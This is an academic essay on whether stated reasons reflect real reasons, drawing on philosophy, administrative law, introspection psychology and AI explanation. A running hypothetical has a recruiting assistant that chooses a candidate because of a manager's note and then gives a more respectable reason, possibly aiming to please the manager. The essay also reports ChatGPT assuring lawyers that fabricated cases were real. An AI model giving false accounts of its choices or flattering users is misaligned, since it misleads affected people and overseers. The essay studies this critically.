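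The standards so far treat a stated reason as a true or false report of something that has already happened. Richard Moran's work suggests a different approach, which starts from belief. Someone who is asked whether she believes it will rain usually considers whether it will rain, rather than examining her own mind. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015) explain in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* that, on Moran's view, her answer carries authority because what she thinks is up to her, and in answering she takes responsibility for it rather than giving expert testimony about her own psychology.

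Matthew Boyle extends the idea from what people believe to why they believe it. Someone who reasons "There are grey clouds, so it will rain" can normally know, without further evidence about herself, that she expects rain because of the clouds. In *‘Making up Your Mind’ and the Activity of Reason*, Boyle also argues that a rational person's belief is itself an "act of reason" for as long as she holds it, and rejects the view that people exercise control over their beliefs only when they deliberate.

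Keeling (2018), in *Knowing Our Reasons*, doubts that people find their reasons for a belief by reconsidering the whole question. If they did, they would sometimes change their minds halfway, and would quite often answer "Why do you believe that?" with "Actually, I don't", which people rarely do. Keeling suggests that people ask themselves the narrower question of what justifies the belief, then give the answer as their reason.

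This method is uncomfortably close to rationalising. Keeling argues that it is still reliable enough to yield knowledge, because the considerations that come to mind most easily tend to be the ones the person relies on. She recognises that this is an empirical claim. She also says explicitly that the method reveals a person's current reason for an attitude, not their original reason for forming it.

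The difference matters less for beliefs than for acts. A woman who came to trust her doctor because of his manner may now trust him because of his results, and she can then correctly give his results as her reason. Philosophers disagree even about this. *A historical theory of believing for reasons* defends the view that the reasons for which someone holds a belief are fixed by how she came to hold it. But an act that is over cannot acquire a new reason. If the manager asks the assistant "Why do you recommend Ben?", it may be enough for the assistant to give a reason it now stands by. "Why did you choose Ben?" is about the past, so a reason the assistant first adopted afterwards would be the wrong answer.

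*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) summarises Robert Brandom's account of what standing by a reason involves. On this account, a speaker who gives a reason undertakes commitments, can lose the entitlement to them when something incompatible comes to light, and is bound by how he then repairs or withdraws what he said. An assistant that cites Ben's extra year of experience has committed itself to treating experience as relevant. If it learns that Clara has more experience, it must change its recommendation, explain why experience no longer decides the matter, or withdraw the reason.

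Muhammad applied this test to one answer from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet, on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. One probe introduced morally loaded language, and another asked the model to assume a research finding that contradicted an optimistic premise in its answer. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing claims. A single answer can illustrate how to apply the standard but provides little evidence about language models in general.

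Strijbos and de Bruin apply the idea to conduct as well as conversation. They argue that people explain themselves partly to shape what they will do, so how good an explanation is also depends on whether the speaker lives up to it. In their example, a parent's spouse eventually stops listening because the parent keeps sincerely concluding that time with the children matters more than promotion, yet goes on working late.

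Strijbos and de Bruin use the example against Moran, who treats self-management techniques as a way of manipulating one's mind from outside. They reply that the parent needs to find out what keeps him at the office and guard against it, and that doing so for good reasons is a way of taking responsibility. They prefer Victoria McGeer's account, which makes self-regulation central.

None of this shows that the reason moved the agent. The assistant could choose Ben because of the note, cite his experience, and then consistently judge the next fifty pairs of applicants by experience. It would have kept its commitment, but its account of the first choice would still be false. Strijbos and de Bruin say only that later conduct partly offsets the damage a false account of the past does to a speaker's authority.

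### Why the time of the reason matters

In US administrative law, an agency cannot defend a decision in court with a reason it did not rely on when it made the decision. This rule goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought preferred shares in it while its reorganisation was before the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders, and based its order on principles it believed the courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such rule. The Commission then defended the order by citing its experience with reorganisations, but the Court would not consider that ground because the Commission had not based the order on it.

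The Commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time giving reasons drawn from its experience and the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Reasons that came too late to support the original decision could therefore support a new one.

*DHS v. Regents* (2020) applied the rule to reasons that a government department added after its decision. In 2017 the acting secretary of homeland security, Elaine Duke, ended DACA, a programme that shielded from deportation many people who had come to the United States as children. She said the programme was unlawful. A court found this explanation inadequate, and the next secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memorandum defending the decision with additional policy reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, held that Nielsen could either explain Duke's original reasons more fully or make a new decision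 for new reasons, following the procedure for doing so. Because she had left Duke's decision in place, the Court disregarded the new reasons.

Roberts argued that the rule makes agencies accountable, because the people affected can respond to the reasons while the matter is still open. He also argued that it gives the public some confidence that the reasons are more than convenient positions for a lawsuit, and that it spares courts from reviewing reasons that keep changing. Justice Kavanaugh dissented on this point, arguing that the rule is meant to stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court and should not prevent the head of an agency from giving a fuller account.

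The rule governs which reasons an agency may rely on, but it does not guarantee that those reasons were the real ones, because an agency can prepare a rationalisation before it acts. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary had said at the time that he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back.

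A company could adopt a similar rule for its recruiting assistant. The assistant would record its reason with each recommendation, and could later clarify that reason but not replace it. If the manager asked "Why Ben?" and received a new reason, the company would have to run the comparison again. This would protect Clara against changing justifications, but not against a false reason recorded at the start.

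### The case for rationalising

In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman describes rationalisation as a process in which someone acts, constructs the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and then often adopts them. Cushman argues that the resulting story about the past is fictional but useful.

The argument depends on behaviour having many influences besides reasoning. Habits, instincts and social norms can contain information that a person has never put into words. Suppose a cook always soaks a certain bean overnight because everyone in the village does. Asked why, the cook decides that the beans must be harmful if they aren't soaked. That thought did not cause the soaking, but it may well be true, since the custom may have survived because it kept people from falling ill. The made-up reason has turned information contained in a custom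 into a belief the cook can reason with, for example when deciding what to do with an unfamiliar bean.

Critics replied in the same journal, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Neil Levy argued that people often have no need to attribute such beliefs to themselves, and that doing so can be harmful. Levy thought the main benefit goes to others, who can learn from the reasons and build on them. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka argued that rationalisation can help people by making their beliefs less accurate, and that its main advantage may be to make people more predictable, and so more attractive, as partners. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer doubted that rationalisation is common, except when people choose between options of similar merit.

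These replies weaken Cushman's claim that rationalising tends to give people better beliefs, but not the simpler point that a reason someone invents today can be the reason they act on tomorrow. Similarly, the assistant's explanation of why it chose Ben might influence its next comparison if the explanation is still in the conversation. Clara would then have a good reason to take the explanation seriously as a guide to later recommendations, but it would not better explain the first one.

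The right standard depends on how someone wants to use the stated reason. Clara wants to know why she lost, so the reason must at least have helped cause the choice. A manager who plans to use the assistant again may care more about whether it will keep to the reason it gave.

| Standard | What it requires | When the reason must be present | What would defeat a claim to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
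| Practical knowledge (Anscombe) | The agent knows what it is doing and why, and does not learn this by observing the act | During the act, as part of the agent's own understanding of it | The agent first arrived at the reason when someone asked, or had to infer it from what it had done |
| Cause (Davidson) | A favourable attitude and a matching belief cause the act in the right way | When it produces the act, though the agent may be unaware of it | The reason had no part in producing the act, or produced it by a deviant route, as with the climber |
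| Consideration (Singh) | The agent represents the consideration as favouring the act, and this explains the act in the right way | At the time of the act, though the consideration may be false | The agent took it to favour the act only later, or did so at the time but acted on something else, as Jordy did |
| Commitment (Moran, Boyle, Brandom) | The agent stands by the reason and accepts what follows from it | From the time the agent gives the reason, which may be after the act | The agent ignores the reason in later conduct, or meets a contradiction without revising or withdrawing it |

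## How well people report their own reasons

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people explain their choices by secretly controlling something that influences a choice and then asking people why they made it. Many of the explanations are wrong. These experiments help us judge how much we can fairly ask of an AI system, because a standard that people fail every day cannot be the one we normally apply when we ask someone why they did something.

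### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

In the best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, report that people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. A similar survey of 378 people, with four different nightgowns, also found a bias towards the right.

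In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to bring "Tide" to mind. Eight cues of this kind raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

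People also named influences that had made no difference. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of them said it had lowered at least one.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by remembering how they made it. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. If so, an outsider's guess should be just as accurate. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Versions of the file differed in whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. The researchers also varied whether the readers expected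 to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and said how each factor had influenced their ratings. Other people, who had not seen a file, guessed how each factor would influence such ratings.

The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the factors' real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
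|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers accurately reported what affected their judgements of intelligence, but outsiders' guesses were also accurate, correlating 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

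Nisbett and Wilson's evidence has several weaknesses, some of which they pointed out themselves. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A hidden influence may have been only one of several causes, and not the most important. If a cue doubles the number of students who say "Tide", about half of those who say it would have done so anyway, and for them "My mother uses Tide" may be accurate. Nisbett and Wilson also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we cannot infer from their results how often people are wrong in daily life.

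Another problem with the job-applicant study is that each reader saw only one version of the file, so the researchers could measure the factors' effects only by comparing group averages. If one reader knew that the spilled coffee had put her off, the averages would not have shown it. Early critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. One reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

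More recent work measures each person's accuracy separately. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose repeatedly between options with several attributes, such as the size of a home, and then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the whole method they had used, two to three times the rate expected by chance. Decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their own weights. People seem to report fairly well on considerations they deliberately compare, but badly on influences they would never have thought relevant.

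### When the speaker has no access to the reason

Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half processes the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half produces speech. After the operation, an experimenter can show a picture to only the right half.

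Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a split-brain patient known as P.S. in their 1978 book *The Integrated Mind*. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snow scene to the right half, then asked him to choose matching pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, P.S. replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snow was the obvious reason for the shovel, but the left half of his brain, which produced the answer, had not received the image of the snow.

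Gazzaniga attributed such answers to what NEJM Clinician describes as an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex, which tries to make sense of things, even for the wrong reasons. The case of P.S. shows how easily a person can give a fluent and sincere explanation without the relevant information. It is weaker evidence about healthy people, who usually have that information and may well use it. An AI model that receives only its old recommendation in a new conversation is in a position more like his than theirs.

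### Reasons for choices people did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no experimental research programme had continued the work of Nisbett and Wilson's famous article. They offered their own method, choice blindness, as a remedy. It can expose a false explanation from a single person, whereas the stockings experiment revealed only a pattern across a group.

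*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the original experiment. The researchers showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. Including every switch they identified in later interviews raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent.

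People explained switched photographs with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their genuine choices. In some explanations, they cited features that only the rejected face had. A man who had picked a blonde woman, for example, might say he chose her for her dark hair. In others, they described their original choice, for instance by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have spotted a switch like this.

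Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of these results, in which people usually confabulate and special evidence is needed to show that a report is truthful. The similarity between the two sets of explanations only weakly supports this reading, because a true account and an invented one can sound alike.

A more basic objection is that people may notice the switch and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (December 2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. In eight of thirty trials, the screen then showed the photograph they had rejected. Participants reported 56 per cent of these switches at the time. When they were later told about the switches and asked to pick out the pairs involved, they identified 83 per cent of those they had not reported. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had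 also widened more at unreported switches than at photographs they had chosen.

Ten of the 41 never mentioned a switch during the task. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the photograph on the screen. If they remembered correctly, these people knew what they had chosen and were playing along rather than confabulating.

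This result does not fully carry over to the original experiment. When Grassi and colleagues tested 23 other people with black-and-white faces, participants later picked out only 29 per cent of the switches they had not mentioned, perhaps because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. People also find it easier to blame a computer or a slip of the finger than to accuse the person who just handed them a photograph. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

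Some of the original researchers reply that studies have repeatedly found no link between choice blindness and the wish to please. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) gave 80 people a button for saying that they preferred the other face. When the computer switched the faces, people still accepted the wrong one 77 per cent of the time. In another condition, the cursor veered towards the face people did not want, but the computer then displayed the one they did want. People rejected it 59 per cent of the time. Politeness cannot easily explain these rejections, since a polite participant would have accepted whichever face appeared. People who noticed the switch but said nothing probably account for part of the original result, but some people do seem to lose track of what they chose.

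### Asking during the task and asking afterwards

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought the timing and wording of the question mattered more than Nisbett and Wilson had allowed. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argued that people can report whatever they are attending to at the time. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem only has to say what is already on their mind, but someone who explains the solution later has to remember it, and may guess at what they have forgotten. On this view, many of Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave poor answers because the questions were about things they had never attended to.

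Nisbett and Wilson agreed that delay makes reports worse. They expected explanations to become more stereotyped as people forgot the details and relied on general theories about behaviour. But they asked most of their questions within minutes or seconds of the choice, so asking soon afterwards is not enough when the person never noticed the influence.

Researchers can now use language models to analyse large numbers of verbal reports. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* uses 44,038 transcripts of people thinking aloud as they made risky choices. Predictions of those choices based on a language model's analysis of the transcripts were more accurate than those of classic psychological models or neural networks.

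Explanations that people give after choosing can be informative too. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff, 2026), people chose between monetary lotteries and explained each choice in their own words. A language model then identified which reasons from a set list, such as avoiding a big loss, appeared in each explanation. *The Anatomy of Risky Choice*, an earlier conference paper on the project by the same researchers, describes 86 participants who made 20 choices each, and a list of nearly 50 reasons.

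The reasons people gave matched their choices in 95 per cent of trials. This is weak evidence that the reasons were the real ones, because someone who invented a reason afterwards would also invent one that fitted the choice. The typical reasons for each lottery also predicted new choices about as well as established models did, and reasons taken from the reports gave a simpler account of people's decisions than reasons inferred from the choices alone. These two results are stronger evidence, and they show that the reports contain real information about how people decide. Some of the reports' accuracy could still come from a good general theory of how people gamble, which an outsider might share. Lotteries are also an easy case, since the important considerations are the prizes and probabilities, which everyone can see.

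### Not knowing the cause and not knowing the reason

The shoppers did not know that the stockings' position on the table had influenced them, but it is less clear that they were wrong about their reasons, because hardly anyone would treat position as a reason to think one pair was better made.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, point out that the shoppers knew which pair they had chosen but could not identify what caused the choice. Whether this counts as a failure of self-knowledge depends on whether self-knowledge includes knowing how one's choices came about. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a stronger objection, that people introspect the deciding itself and researchers confused this with the causes of the decision.

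The experiment does not rule out that the shoppers chose for colour or texture, although Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett think we can safely infer that they did not. Suppose a woman takes the last pair because it seems to her to have the finest knit, and it seems so partly because she saw it last. She is wrong about the stockings, but "It had the finest knit" correctly states the consideration she acted on, just as Alice's reason for taking allergy medication was an allergic reaction she was not having. If another woman takes the last pair out of habit and thinks of the knit only when the interviewer asks, the same answer is a rationalisation. Both women would add to the same bias towards the right. Asking people to judge each pair's knit before they chose would have helped to tell the two cases apart.

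Experiments can still provide evidence about people's reasons. If Davidson is right that the reason someone acted on must be among the causes of the act, evidence that a consideration had no influence is evidence that it was not the reason. P.S. is the clearest example, because nothing suggests that a dirty chicken shed influenced his choice of the shovel.

Choice blindness is harder to classify. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett imagine Helena, who chooses a blue dress because it is brighter but finds a grey one in her bag when she gets home. She believes that she chose the grey dress, and tells her flatmate that it is more elegant. On one interpretation, she is mistaken about both her choice and her preference. On the other, which Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett favour in at least some cases, she now prefers the grey dress and correctly says why, but does not realise that she has changed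 her mind.

If they are right, Helena would choose the grey dress if she returned to the shop, and they cite a study in which people's later choices did shift in this way. The evidence from Vogel and colleagues is mixed. People were less likely to choose their original favourite again after the cursor had veered away from it, but an ordinary switch of faces had no statistically significant effect on later choices. Even if Helena has changed her mind, that would show only that she knows what she prefers now. "It is more elegant" is still the wrong explanation of her original choice, because she chose the blue dress.

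In an interview by Mölder (2025), *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, the philosopher Emma Borg says that adults typically, though not always, do what they do for the reasons they have. Psychologists often cite people's reliance on mental shortcuts as evidence against this. Borg replies that a shortcut may be a rule of thumb that considers only some of the evidence, and that someone using it can still be responding to reasons. This is a good reply to the claim that people are irrational, but it does not show that they report their reasons accurately, because a person might respond sensibly to evidence and still misdescribe what she responded to.

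We do not ordinarily expect people to know every cause of what they do, so nobody would call the first shopper dishonest or confused because she had never heard of position effects. But when a shopper gives the knit as her reason, we expect it to have mattered to her when she chose, and for the second shopper it had not.

### Questioning an AI system

The experimenters could identify false explanations because they had their own record of which face each person had pointed to and what each half of P.S.'s brain had seen. A company that uses the recruiting assistant should likewise save the exact file the assistant received and the recommendation it made, before anyone asks for an explanation. The manager can also use this record to check that a question about the recommendation is accurate. If the manager mistakenly asks "Why Clara?" when the assistant recommended someone else, a fluent defence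 of Clara may only show that the assistant goes along with what users tell it. Researchers have adapted the choice-blindness method to test language models for this.

Asking early is also better, but it can affect the choice. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett mention research in which people who gave reasons for the state of their romantic relationships adopted attitudes that did not predict their later behaviour. The company could run the same comparison with and without a request for reasons and see whether the recommendation changes.

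Even if the manager's note influenced the recommendation, "He has more experience" is not necessarily a rationalisation, because Ben's experience may have influenced it too. To find out, the company has to test the influence of both.

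## Whether an AI system has reasons to report

Suppose the company finds that Ben's experience did influence the recommendation. His experience is then an explanatory reason, but the assistant may not have acted for that reason. In the hoovering example, the woman's bad night was also an explanatory reason, but it was not her reason for hoovering. If the assistant cannot act for reasons, every reason it gives for a choice is a rationalisation, however well it matches the causes. Philosophers disagree about whether systems like this can act for reasons. The question is easier for some older programs, because anyone who inspects them can find the goals they acted on.

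### Programs that store their goals

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1968 and 1970. The program moves simulated blocks around a table in response to typed English and answers questions about what it has done. *Winograd's SHRDLU*, a summary of the project, includes a dialogue in which a user asks for a stack made of two red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. A pyramid is standing on one of the red blocks, so the program moves the pyramid off first. Later the user asks why it picked up the pyramid, then asks "why" about each answer. The program answers that it did so to get rid of the pyramid, to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, to build the stack, and finally "because you asked me to".

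SHRDLU carries out an instruction by creating a goal, and then smaller goals for whatever has to happen first. It keeps part of this tree of goals in memory, and answers a "why" question by moving from an action to the goal above it. It lifted the pyramid because it had the goal of clearing the red cube, so the goal it gives as its reason is the one that caused the move.

The exchange meets Davidson's standard if a stored goal can count as a favourable attitude and stored information about the blocks as a belief. Together they produced the move by the planned route, unlike in the climber's case. The answers also form a series like the one Anscombe described for the man at the pump. The goals existed while the program was acting, and it can report why it moved the blocks without looking at them. It is much less clear whether this amounts to knowledge.

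Singh's standard requires SHRDLU to represent the need to clear the cube as favouring the move. A stored link between a goal and a means might be enough, since Singh does not require a belief or the ability to express one. The dialogue does not show that SHRDLU meets the commitment standard, because the user never challenges its reasons and SHRDLU never has to withdraw one.

When the user asks SHRDLU why it dropped a block it had not dropped, it replies that it cannot explain a non-existent event. Many participants in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they had not made. SHRDLU avoids this mistake because it checks its record for the event before it looks for a reason.

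Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs whose designers build in goals, plans for achieving them, and conditions for choosing between plans. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to get coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, decent free coffee from Ann's office if Ann is in, or good coffee from a shop if it has money. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen.

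When asked why it fetched its own card, the program searches its tree of goals and finds six factors. Its goal was to get kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was out. It also preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two of these factors remain, which are that it had its own card and preferred to use it.

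Even here, the explanation is partly guesswork. The program has a record of the agent's goals and of the conditions that held, but in the basic method it infers the agent's preferences from its choice. It assumes that the agent placed less value on any option it could have taken but didn't. Even an agent that picked at random between its own card and a colleague's would therefore report a preference. Winikoff notes that designers can make these answers more precise by adding information about how each option affects the agent's values.

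In programs like these, behaviour depends on stored knowledge, so different knowledge would usually have led to different behaviour. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that chatbots lack this connection. A chatbot may recite the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move. A model trained on texts that misstate the rules but contain correctly played games would even play by one set of rules while reciting another. This shows that training does not guarantee the connection, but not that trained models never have it. Similarly, a programmer could write a version of SHRDLU that prints invented goals.

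### The case for reasons in trained systems

Nobody writes a tree of goals into a neural network that ranks job applicants. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such a system can have reasons anyway. In their example, a manager called Herbert places an applicant, April, among the best three, but the company's system does not. The system may have detected that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, or it may be biased against her as a Black woman. Herbert cannot settle the disagreement sensibly unless he knows why the system ranked her lower. Baum and colleagues think he needs its motivating reasons, and their argument that it has some runs roughly as follows:

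1. A motivating reason is a consideration that a decision-maker relies on and that, in its eyes, favours the decision.
2. A consideration can favour a decision "in its eyes" without any awareness. It is enough that the information plays the right role in determining the output.
3. Information about the applicants plays this role in the hiring system.
4. The hiring system therefore has motivating reasons.

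Most of the disagreement is about whether a functional role is enough. Baum and colleagues do not specify the role exactly, which makes it hard to tell motivating reasons from other causes. They discuss a program that labels a picture "wolf" because there is snow in it, and call the snow the reason for the prediction. If the snow counts as a motivating reason, the length of Ben's CV could too, provided it pushed the assistant towards him.

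Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a system may have no decision process of the relevant kind, or one that people cannot access or understand. They reply that explanations of human actions also simplify far more complex processes. If there is no process to describe, researchers can still interpret the system's behaviour from outside, for example by building a simpler model that makes nearly the same recommendations about similar applicants and finding reasons in that model. But the simpler model may reach those recommendations in a different way. It might then help Herbert predict the system's recommendations without showing him what produced them, whereas Baum and colleagues want explanations to cite only information that actually contributed.

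*The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends the same conclusion, starting from the observation that people rely on AI systems because they perform well. The 2022 article suggests that this might matter because a system that gives good recommendations in a broad range of situations, and not by luck, is responding to facts that favour those recommendations. Critics can accept this and still deny that the system treats those facts as reasons, since a pocket calculator also works very well and hardly anyone thinks it has reasons for its answers.

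### Beliefs, desires and intentions

On Davidson's standard, the recruiting assistant needs a belief about Ben and a favourable attitude towards choosing people like him to have a reason for its choice. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have such states. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. A second program, which read only the model's activations, identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

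Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, because these also require stable dispositions to act. The best evidence comes from agents that write software. They divide a task into smaller goals, test their code and try something else when a plan fails. But users set their goals, they start each session without memories of earlier ones, and their behaviour results from several kinds of training and instruction with no clear order of priority.

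The first two points should not count for much when judging a single recommendation. A human recruiter also gets the goal of filling a post from an employer, and the assistant compares Ben and Clara within one session. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability a more serious problem. A slight change in a request's wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to believe that a single goal explains the behaviour.

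They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the variation. The second possibility should worry Clara, since an assistant that aims to please the manager would have a motive both to choose Ben because of the note and to give a more respectable reason.

Patrick Butlin argues that model-based reinforcement learning systems already act for reasons. These systems choose actions by representing what each one would lead to and how valuable the result would be. Butlin concludes that they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this shows only that they can pursue goals. The human brain also represents movements and their likely results in ways that a person can neither experience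 nor reflect on, and Dung does not want to count those processes as acting for reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether these conditions are necessary.

### The case against

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, applies the distinction between explanatory and motivating reasons to robots. Oversleeping can explain why someone missed a lecture, but it is not a consideration the person acted on. A robot's programming and surroundings can explain its behaviour in the same way. Anyone who thinks robots act for reasons has to show that robots also act on considerations they take to favour what they do. The causal explanation does not rule this out, since human actions also have causes, in the brain.

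Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that trained systems cannot meet this demand under either main kind of theory. Graff's targets include Baum and colleagues and the philosopher John Zerilli, who has explicitly defended the idea that explanation methods reveal a system's reasons.

According to causal and dispositional theories, acting for a reason involves an attitude towards what one ought to do. Graff argues that it is unclear how an opaque model's internal states could produce such an attitude. Baum and colleagues would answer that information with the right function is enough without it.

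On interpretive theories, a reason explanation shows why a decision seemed right to the decision-maker. The decision-maker must have recognisable beliefs and concerns, and whoever explains the decision must be able to describe accurately why it seemed right. Graff denies that opaque models, or the methods designed to explain them, meet these conditions. This is convincing for a program that can only highlight parts of a picture, but the recruiting assistant can keep answering questions about why Ben seemed the better choice. Whether its answers are accurate is an empirical question, which Graff's argument does not settle in advance for every language model.

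Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, is mainly concerned with moral responsibility. The argument has these steps:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to its actions can be morally responsible.
2. Commitment requires states that have meaning for the agent itself, and the ability to regard actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models lack such states and such an ability.
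5. Language models therefore cannot be morally responsible.

The fourth step matters most for stated reasons. Keshet supports it by arguing that a model's outputs come from statistical patterns and a random draw among possible tokens, so the model neither weighs reasons nor chooses. The draw is a weak part of this argument. Suppose the assistant writes "Ben" with a probability of 0.9 when Ben's CV shows seven years' experience, and 0.5 when it shows six. The draw determines each recommendation, but the extra year makes "Ben" much more likely. Keshet could reply that a fact can raise a probability without the model recognising it as a reason. That may be true, but it would also be true of a model that always picked the most likely token, so the reply doesn't depend on the draw.

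Keshet also describes models as learning only to predict human text. Goldstein and Levinstein note that developers usually add another stage of training, in which people or other AI systems rate the model's responses. They also argue that representing the world may help a model to predict text, so training it to predict does not show that it represents nothing. Keshet would say that such representations still mean nothing to the model itself, but Baum and colleagues do not require them to mean anything to it.

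Keshet's best example is about commitment. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and elsewhere justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two claims or treat either as binding. If Keshet is right, the model fails the commitment standard. It could still meet Davidson's standard, because someone can act on a reason and later abandon it.

### Whether an explanation can reach the reasons

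An AI system could have reasons and still be unable to report them. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model produces an explanation by running again and predicting more text. Sarkar holds that the model has no access to facts about how it produced its earlier output, such as the activations involved, so its explanation has no special authority. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" and thinks that even the word "rationalisation" suggests too much reflection. As an example of the danger, Sarkar describes lawyers in New York who asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had invented were real and were assured that they were.

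The claim about access is too strong when the explanation comes in the same conversation. Afendulev and colleagues found that a model's report of where its answer came from could depend on states stored while it was answering. Sarkar's argument works better for a new conversation that contains only the recommendation. Even then, an explanation can be true without any access to the process. Outsiders, for example, correctly guessed what had influenced readers' judgements of an applicant's intelligence.

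### Playing a game, or giving grounds

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, accepts that language models have many beliefs but credits them with only one basic desire. He deliberately uses a generous theory, on which a system has a belief or desire if attributing it helps predict what the system will do. When he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also answered that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that a reader called Sally should go to Berdychiv if she wants to see where Balzac, her favourite author, was married. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

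He sees no similar case for saying that ChatGPT wants to inform or help anyone, because it has no needs that communication could satisfy. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves people can predict by assuming only that it wants to play chess. ChatGPT plays a "chat game", whose aim is to produce replies that are cooperative by human standards. On his account, it named Berdychiv because it wanted to play this game and believed that the answer was a suitable move. It believed the answer was suitable because it believed that Balzac was married there and that this information was relevant.

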